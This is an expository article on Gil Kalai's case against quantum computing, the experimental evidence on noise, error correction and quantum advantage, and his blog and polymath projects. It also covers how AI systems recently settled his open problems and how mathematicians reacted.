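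Theorists also relaxed the assumption that errors are independent. John Preskill showed in 2012 that error correction works with correlated noise if the noise's joint effects weaken fast enough as the number of qubits involved, or the distance between them, grows. Kalai doubts that they do. In 2015 he and Greg Kuperberg proved that error correction can survive even noise that spreads from qubit to qubit. Kuperberg took this as an answer to Kalai's skepticism, while Kalai thought it clarified that noise would have to depend on the computation's future as well as its past to defeat error correction.

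During the debate, Kalai proposed "Conjecture C", meant to separate the states that experimenters can make today from those that need error correction. For each group of qubits, he took the distance from its state to the nearest state in which some part of the group is not entangled with the rest. He conjectured that for any state a noisy quantum computer prepares, the sum of these distances over all groups is at most a polynomial in the number of qubits.

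Steven Flammia and Harrow replied with W states, which are equal combinations of the $n$ states in which exactly one of $n$ qubits is 1. The total for a W state is at least $2^{n-4}$, or about $8\times10^{28}$ for 100 qubits. They argued that W states are easy to make, for instance by letting a cloud of atoms absorb a single long-wavelength photon, and that experimenters had already made one with eight trapped ions.

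Kalai (2022), in *Conjecture C Still Stands*, answered that nobody had shown the total stays exponential once noise disturbs the state, and that NISQ devices could not make large W states accurately. He proposed W states of 20, 30, 50 and 100 qubits as benchmarks. He had expected large totals only for complicated states, and he admits that the example surprised him. His reply leaves the conjecture open, but the conjecture still does not serve its original purpose. Even if noise spoils every real W state, his measure does not distinguish simple entanglement from the kind a quantum computer needs.

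### Evidence on correlated errors

Aaronson considers the correlated-noise prediction largely refuted. If 1,000 gates each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the whole circuit should run without error about 37% of the time. Experiments at Google, Quantinuum and elsewhere have followed this rule. Kalai replies in *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing* (2026) that he never predicted otherwise. He is right that the rule does not settle the matter, because it gives only the chance of an error-free run, while his conjecture is about how many qubits fail together when errors occur.

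Experimenters have found some correlated errors. *Notes on Google Willow* (dyb, 2024) reports that Google's error rates with repetition codes stopped falling at about $10^{-10}$, a floor that Google traced to rare bursts of errors. These codes protect only an ordinary bit, so they do not need the large entangled states that Kalai's conjecture is about. The quantum computing researcher Gidney treats cosmic rays and similar disturbances as problems to identify and fix. Kalai excludes cosmic rays from his conjecture, but thinks other apparent engineering problems could be symptoms of a basic obstacle.

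A direct test needs only three qubits. An experimenter would entangle A and C through B, run the procedure on 16 known input combinations, and reconstruct how often joint errors occur. A rate near $t^2$ on several kinds of hardware would refute the conjecture in its present form. A rate near $t$ that no known defect explained would be a serious problem for the standard models. Kalai thinks today's machines could run this test, but he accepts a critic's point that most experimenters won't bother because they consider the conjecture so unlikely.

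### Evidence from larger codes

In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a 105-qubit chip. Google compared surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, and each increase in distance cut the logical error rate by more than half, to about 0.14% per round of correction at distance 7. In earlier attempts, error correction had typically got worse as researchers added qubits, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024). Willow only stores a logical qubit and does not yet perform error-corrected gates, as Ezratty (2024) points out in *Inside Google Willow*.

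This result conflicts with Kalai's prediction, which he still maintained in 2022, that distance-5 surface codes of good quality were out of reach. In an April 2026 interview, he told Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra, that error-correction experiments were progress but "not strong enough so far to refute my theory". He would like to examine Google's data. His September 2026 paper uses a distance-15 code as its example of an unattainable state. Unless the Willow data are flawed, the distance-5 prediction holds only if "good quality" means better than Google achieved.

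Larger codes would also test the correlated-noise conjecture. In Kalai's simple model with $t=0.5\%$, a burst hits a third of the qubits about once in 1,200 rounds. After such a burst, reading the logical qubit gives the right answer only about half the time, so the logical error rate could not fall much below 0.04% however large the code. Willow's 0.14% is above this limit, but two more reductions like those Google observed would take it below. If logical error rates kept falling well past that point, including during gates, that would count heavily against both of Kalai's arguments. If they stopped falling on every kind of hardware and no defect explained it, that would support him.

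Kalai gave a more general limit on 20 May 2025, in a public debate in Prague with Matthias Christandl of the University of Copenhagen. Christandl argued that physicists have already created qubits and that useful quantum computers will follow. Kalai accepted that the qubits exist, but argued that their inherent properties rule out useful quantum computers. When Christandl asked what level of improvement engineers could not achieve, Kalai said he expected a hundredfold improvement in the quality of physical qubits and gates to be out of reach, according to learned.cz's *Quantum Duel* (2025). A gate that now fails once in 1,000 times would then fail once in 100,000. Boger notes that gate errors have already fallen from around 10% to between 1% and 0.1%. In written answers to audience questions after the debate, Kalai said that he and Christandl use the same models of noisy quantum computers,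 but that he expects efforts to reduce errors to hit a barrier. He also agreed that a working error-corrected computer would show he was wrong to infer engineering barriers from computational complexity.

### Evidence on quantum advantage

Kalai told Boger that Google's 2019 experiment, if it stands, "directly refutes" his conjecture about NISQ devices. Google ran random circuits on its 53-qubit Sycamore chip and sampled the output. It estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task that Sycamore completed in 200 seconds. According to Quantum Pirates, in *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC, AT&T and D-Wave, ZuriQ, Multiverse*, IBM soon proposed a method that would take about 2.5 days, and later algorithms did much better. These faster methods largely undercut the 2019 claim of advantage, but they do not mean that the device malfunctioned.

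Kalai also doubts Google's data. Google scored its samples by how often they contained strings that the ideal circuit makes likely. A perfect device scores about 1 and a source of random strings scores 0. An ordinary computer has to simulate the circuit to calculate the score, so Google had to extrapolate the scores for the hardest circuits from easier ones. Kalai, Yosef Rinott, Tomer Shoham and later Carsten Voelkmann found that the samples deviate substantially from Google's noise model. They also consider the scores suspiciously close to Google's advance predictions, and say that some of the raw data needed to check this are missing. They are also concerned that calibration may have fed information from classical simulations into the results.

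A newer critique concerns an imbalance between zeros and ones. Sycamore misread a 1 as a 0 about 5.5% of the time and a 0 as a 1 about 2.3% of the time, so its samples should contain extra zeros. In theory, energy loss during gates should add still more. In *Analysis of asymmetric errors in NISQ experiments*, Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2026) found no sign of these additional zeros in Sycamore's circuits of 12 to 53 qubits. At 53 qubits, reading errors alone should make zeros outnumber ones by 3.2 percentage points, but the actual surplus was 2.9. In 12-qubit circuits run on an IBM simulator, the surplus was 4.2 points, of which reading errors accounted for only 2.1.

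This is puzzling, but it is weak evidence that the experiment was flawed. Google published two sets of reading errors. For 12 qubits, they predict surpluses of 3.8 and 2.9 points, and that difference is large enough to hide a modest effect from the gates. Kalai and colleagues also found no extra zeros in data from later Google chips or from a Chinese device. A general gap between theory and hardware would explain that result better than a fault peculiar to the 2019 experiment.

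Later experiments are harder to dismiss. Aaronson points to random circuits of about 100 qubits run at Google and Quantinuum. He agrees with Kalai that noisy devices eventually become easy to simulate as they grow, but argues that these experiments are far from that point. Quantinuum's gates were accurate enough to produce scores of order 1. For Aaronson, the main drawback is that checking the samples directly seems as hard for an ordinary computer as faking them.

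In July 2026 IBM and the Israeli company Qedma, which Aharonov co-founded, announced an experiment whose answer is easier to compare. They simulated a magnet under regular pulses and measured its average magnetization, using software to estimate and remove the effect of noise. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) reports results for 51 and 74 qubits. The 51-qubit results matched classical calculations for as long as those were reliable. At selected later times, they also matched results from Quantinuum's trapped ions, a very different kind of hardware. IBM (2026) says that at the largest scale the leading classical methods no longer agreed with one another, even when run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

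Because the machines agree, a hidden fault in one of them is an unlikely explanation. Their agreement does not prove that the problem is hard for ordinary computers, since a better classical method might still solve it. IBM ran a 127-qubit experiment in 2023, and within weeks researchers had reproduced its results on a laptop. IBM and Qedma released their circuits so that others could try to reproduce their results classically.

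IBM and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment on the same day that used 70 encoded qubits and ran for about 15 minutes. They certified with 95% confidence that the fidelity, a measure of closeness to the ideal state, was at least 0.284. The certificate depends on assumptions about the device, and the team discarded runs in which it detected errors. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) notes that this claim has support from theoretical arguments that the task is hard for classical computers, whereas the Qedma claim rests on the failure of the classical methods tried so far.

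Kalai does not discuss either experiment in his September 2026 paper. He argues that independent checks of the assumptions behind claimed speedups matter more as the claims grow. One photonic experiment is claimed to produce samples that would each take a classical computer more than $10^{42}$ years. Kalai asks for a much smaller demonstration, with half a million samples from random 20-qubit circuits and a score above 0.2, achieved without help from classical simulation. Google claimed to have done this and more in 2019, but Kalai sees no conclusive evidence that anyone has.

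Experiments now challenge Kalai's prediction that NISQ devices cannot show quantum advantage more than any of his others. To maintain it, he has to expect either that these experiments, by several teams on different hardware, are faulty or that better classical algorithms will be found for all of them. An independent team could settle the doubts about data by running his 20-qubit test and publishing everything, but success would not show an advantage because ordinary computers can easily simulate 20 qubits. Using a quantum computer to factor a number far too large for any known classical method would settle both the doubts about data and the question of advantage, because anyone could check the answer by multiplication.

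## The blog, open collaboration and AI in mathematics

Kalai started the blog *Combinatorics and more* in 2008. In *Updates and Plans V* (2026), he estimates that only about 8% of its posts are on quantum computing and quantum physics. More often he poses open problems, explains new theorems or announces conferences. Other mathematicians contribute guest posts.

In the same post, he says he plans to turn his posts and lectures about problems into papers, "somewhat in Erdős' tradition". (Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician famous for the problems he posed.) He also wants to explain and discuss his case against quantum computers, the subject he calls closest to his heart. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he began a series called "To cheer you up in difficult times". He had written 19 of these posts by February 2021, according to a review for the American Mathematical Society, and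 many of them present a new theorem.

One post welcomes the number theorist Peter Sarnak to Israel and discusses Möbius randomness, computational complexity and AI (Combinatorics and more's *Peter Sarnak is Coming to Town*). The Möbius function is 0 for numbers divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. For other numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, so 6 gives 1 and 7 gives −1. These signs look like coin tosses, and around 2010 Kalai conjectured that some limited kinds of computation cannot find a pattern in them. Ben Green soon proved this for circuits with a fixed number of layers.

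*Updates and Plans V* goes from a 1970 newspaper report on the Israeli Mathematical Olympiad, where Kalai won a consolation prize, to problems that anyone can understand. One is to draw as many triangles as possible with corners among $n$ points in space, so that any two are disjoint or touch only at a shared corner. No two triangles can share a side, and each uses three of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of points, so there are at most $n(n-1)/6$ triangles, or 1,650 for 100 points. The best construction Kalai knew of dates from 2002 and gives only about $n^{3/2}$ triangles.

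The post also contains two conjectures that Kalai calls outrageous. One concerns the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice has some chance of producing it. That chance may be so small that random trials would never succeed. Kalai conjectures that whenever such a proof guarantees that a combinatorial structure exists, an efficient algorithm can find one. He warns that the conjecture may have a simple refutation and invites readers to comment. He and Kahn also considered their expectation-threshold conjecture outrageous and probably false, but it has since been proved.

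### Mathematics in the comments

Kalai took working in public further in polymath projects, open attempts by many mathematicians to solve a problem together in blog comments. Timothy Gowers proposed the first one on 27 January 2009 and launched it five days later. The organizer writes a post with the problem and its background, and anyone can reply with an idea, an example or a reason someone else's idea fails. Participants post thoughts before working them out so that others can develop them. When the thread becomes too long to follow, the organizer summarizes it and starts a new post.

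Kalai counts 16 official Polymath projects between 2009 and 2021, with mixed results. The first succeeded, according to The polymath blog, where he also writes. Another settled one of its main questions about intransitive dice, where die A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Polymath14 began unplanned, when readers of Terence Tao's blog solved a problem that Apoorva Khare had posed. Polymath12 did not resolve Rota's basis conjecture, but four mathematicians later proved about half of what the conjecture predicts. Polymath16 was about how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. It had reached its eleventh post by October 2018. The *OpenAI Math Collection* now includes a paper titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors".

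Kalai ran two Polymath projects himself. Polymath3 (2010) was about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and much of the discussion concerned a version without geometry. If the facets of a polytope are numbered, each corner can be described by the set of facets that meet there, and the corners can be grouped by their distance from a chosen starting corner. For a square with sides 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, starting from the corner {1,2}, the first group is {1,2}, the second is {2,3} and {1,4}, and the third is {3,4}.

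If $S$ is a set in one group and $T$ is a set in a later group, every group between them contains a set that includes all the members $S$ and $T$ share. This is because some route from $S$ to $T$ stays on all the facets they have in common. Participants asked how many groups can have this property if the sets do not have to come from a polytope. A polynomial bound would have proved the conjecture, but nobody found one. OpenAI's disproof shows that no such bound exists, because sorting the corners of its polytopes in this way produces more groups than any polynomial allows.

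### The sunflower conjecture

Polymath10 (2015–16) was about sunflowers, which are collections of sets in which every pair shares exactly the same members. The shared members are the core, and the rest of each set is a petal. For example, {1,2,3}, {1,4,5} and {1,6,7} form a sunflower with three petals and core {1}. If no two sets share a member, they also form a sunflower, with an empty core. The sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} do not form a sunflower, because each pair shares a different member.

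Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1960 that any family of more than $r!\,(k-1)^r$ sets of size $r$ contains a sunflower with $k$ petals. To see why, pick as many disjoint sets from the family as possible. If there are at least $k$, any $k$ of them form a sunflower. Otherwise the chosen sets have at most $(k-1)r$ elements in total, and every set in the family contains at least one of them, so some element belongs to at least $1/((k-1)r)$ of the sets in the family. Keep only the sets that contain this element, remove it from each, and repeat the argument with sets of size $r-1$. Any sunflower found this way remains one when the removed elements are added back to its core.

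Each round of this argument loses a factor proportional to the size of the sets. Erdős and Rado conjectured that a constant factor is enough, so that for each $k$ there is a number $C$ such that any family of more than $C^r$ sets of size $r$ contains a sunflower with $k$ petals.

The bound cannot be lower than exponential. Suppose a restaurant serves ten courses with a choice of two dishes for each. There are 1,024 possible orders, each a set of ten dishes. Any three different orders must disagree on some course, and since that course has only two dishes, exactly two of the three orders share a dish there. So no three orders form a sunflower. For sets of size 10, Erdős and Rado's theorem guarantees a sunflower with three petals only when there are more than about 3.7 billion sets.

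Kalai suggested a homological approach, which treats the sets as pieces of a shape (a set of three points is a triangle, for example) and uses algebra to study the shape's holes. Polymath10 ended without a proof. The main advance before 2026 came in 2019, when Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the factor lost per round from about $r$ to little more than $\log r$. They showed that if no group of members appears together in too many of the sets, a random sample of the members is likely to contain a whole set. Splitting the members at random into $k$ parts then gives $k$ disjoint sets, one inside each part. If some group does appear in too many sets, it can go into the core. Park and Pham's proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, which uses batches of random links, grew out of this method.

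In October 2026, *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture*, by Matija Bucić, Fankang He and Lee, settled a related question about sets of any size. It proved that a family of subsets of $\{1,\dots,n\}$ without a $k$-petal sunflower has at most $c^n$ members, where $c<2$ depends on $k$. For large $n$, this is a tiny share of the $2^n$ subsets. The result would have followed from the Erdős–Rado conjecture, which was still open. Five weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI released a proof of the Erdős–Rado conjecture in "An exponential bound for sunflowers". It released its disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture the same day, so both of Kalai's polymath problems now have answers.

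### What Kalai has written about AI

In 2021, Kalai posted about the Ramanujan Machine, a system built by the physicist Ido Kaminer and his collaborators to search by computer for new formulas involving constants such as π. It had produced dozens of conjectures. The blog's AI pages also include a conversation with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and one with ChatGPT about Möbius randomness. Another page is titled "Will AI take over mathematics?"

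In January 2026 Kalai saw a Hebrew news article about progress on the Riemann hypothesis by Larry Guth and James Maynard. He knows both but did not recognize either in the picture, which turned out to be AI-generated. He joked that real people still made the breakthroughs, but "their photographs are optional". The next month he wrote that GPT-5 had solved a problem on Boolean functions from a 2014 list. He planned to try AI tools in his own research and described himself as "cautiously optimistic—perhaps naïve".

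On 3 April Kalai announced a larger experiment. *Polymath Plus AI* (Kalai, Hajaj and Kaminer 2026) proposes polymath projects in which AI agents take part, an idea that came from Nissan Hajaj of Google Research. In the simplest version, the organizer posts a problem and gives the agents a standard prompt with a link to the discussion so far. Each agent then adds a comment, preferably of three or four paragraphs, which can be a new idea, a criticism of an earlier comment, a proof, a counterexample or a computer experiment.

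In the second stage, people would comment as usual while agents connected through a software interface. In later stages, AI would help to run the site and moderate the discussion, and the project would have its own computing tools. Hajaj hopes this will eventually lead to something like Wikipedia, with entries on open problems that people and agents keep updating and working on. Kalai's blog was to try only the first two stages. In *Polymath News and AI*, a short notice on the polymath blog, Kalai (2026) added that the three might later look into resources and tools for such projects. They launched the first project on 5 April.

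AI systems were soon solving well-known problems without such collaboration. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős predicted that this number grows more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, but the model found arrangements that exceed this bound for some fixed $\varepsilon$. Kalai called the result "truly amazing" in a post reproduced with his *Three Interviews* (2026). He compared it to the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, and thought the new result might be important beyond mathematics.

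He also followed what people did with the result. Will Sawin improved the exponent to 1.014, and it later rose to 1.0318. Sawin and three others, inspired by the disproof, refuted another Erdős conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. Pablo Soberón had used language models while brainstorming for a paper on the cascade conjecture, which Kalai posed in 1974.

In June Kalai considered what AI might mean for mathematicians. He had told Boger that if his theory is right, much of the effort put into quantum computing would lead to a dead end but still have scientific, intellectual and personal value. In *Three Interviews* he applied the same idea to research in general, if AI can one day do the jobs of some mathematicians and scientists.

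His post of 24 November was about algebraic complexity, Möbius randomness and the Riemann hypothesis. The last two are related because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the sum of the first $n$ Möbius values grows hardly faster than $\sqrt n$, as it would for coin tosses. The news that week was Anthropic's Lean-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow considered it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

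The proof concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities computed from a square table. For a table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger tables, the permanent is still the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant of an $n\times n$ table with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic's paper shows that the permanent needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ of these operations for some positive constant $c$, which grows faster than any polynomial. Kalai had a personal interest in this area, having said in February that he planned a paper with Mrinal Kumar and Ben Lee Volk on problems that connect algebraic complexity with number theory.

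Four days later Kalai wrote about his two polymath problems. He had put both on his list of projects for polymath with AI, and OpenAI's internal model settled them less than eight months after he announced the plan. The list also includes the growth of the number of parts in Borsuk's problem, which is still open. In February he had been writing a survey of the diameter problem for a journal of open problems, but he wrote that he was "especially happy" about the disproof. He recalled the two polymath projects as an interesting mathematical experience. He had learned of the results in an email from the mathematician Jesús De Loera, who was planning an online seminar to study them.

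Kalai has scheduled a course called "AI for Mathematics" for spring 2027. His writings on AI that are described here are about mathematics, not AI risk or alignment.

### Other mathematicians' reactions

Many mathematicians were less happy. On 11 September 2026 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) introduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while for mathematicians "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem signalled new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. This may never happen if companies rush out answers without explaining them carefully or properly crediting earlier work. The signatories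 also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on such problems. They accept that AI could improve mathematics, but think the outcome depends largely on who controls it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it said solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the proofs, if correct, represented more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

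The number theorist Frank Calegari responded with a guest post on Tao's blog, *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari 2026). He agrees with much of the medallists' criticism. He calls the OpenAI papers "atrociously written", says that they violate mathematicians' standards for giving credit, and notes that some are wrong. But he sees no reason to be sad. He thinks that even if AI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, it would not have "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry. In his view, mathematicians cannot do much about how trillion-dollar companies behave, so they should concentrate on how they themselves hire, publish and train students.

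Doron Zeilberger, a combinatorialist who has long promoted computer proofs and has corresponded with Kalai about AI, welcomes a more drastic change. In *Opinion 196*, Zeilberger (2026) expects mathematics to become like chess and Go. Perhaps fifty "grandmasters" would remain professionals and compete in tournaments, while everyone else proved theorems for fun.

OpenAI changed its approach after the criticism. On 26 October it published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organize groups to study the three results it announced that day.

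Kalai's response is closest to Calegari's. Kalai is glad to have the answers, and he and De Loera have started the explanatory work that the medallists fear will be neglected. The medallists' concern still applies to Kalai's two problems. In a polymath project, discussion comes before the solution, and a reader can follow the ideas that failed as well as the one that worked. OpenAI released finished papers, so mathematicians had to begin their discussion after the problems were solved.
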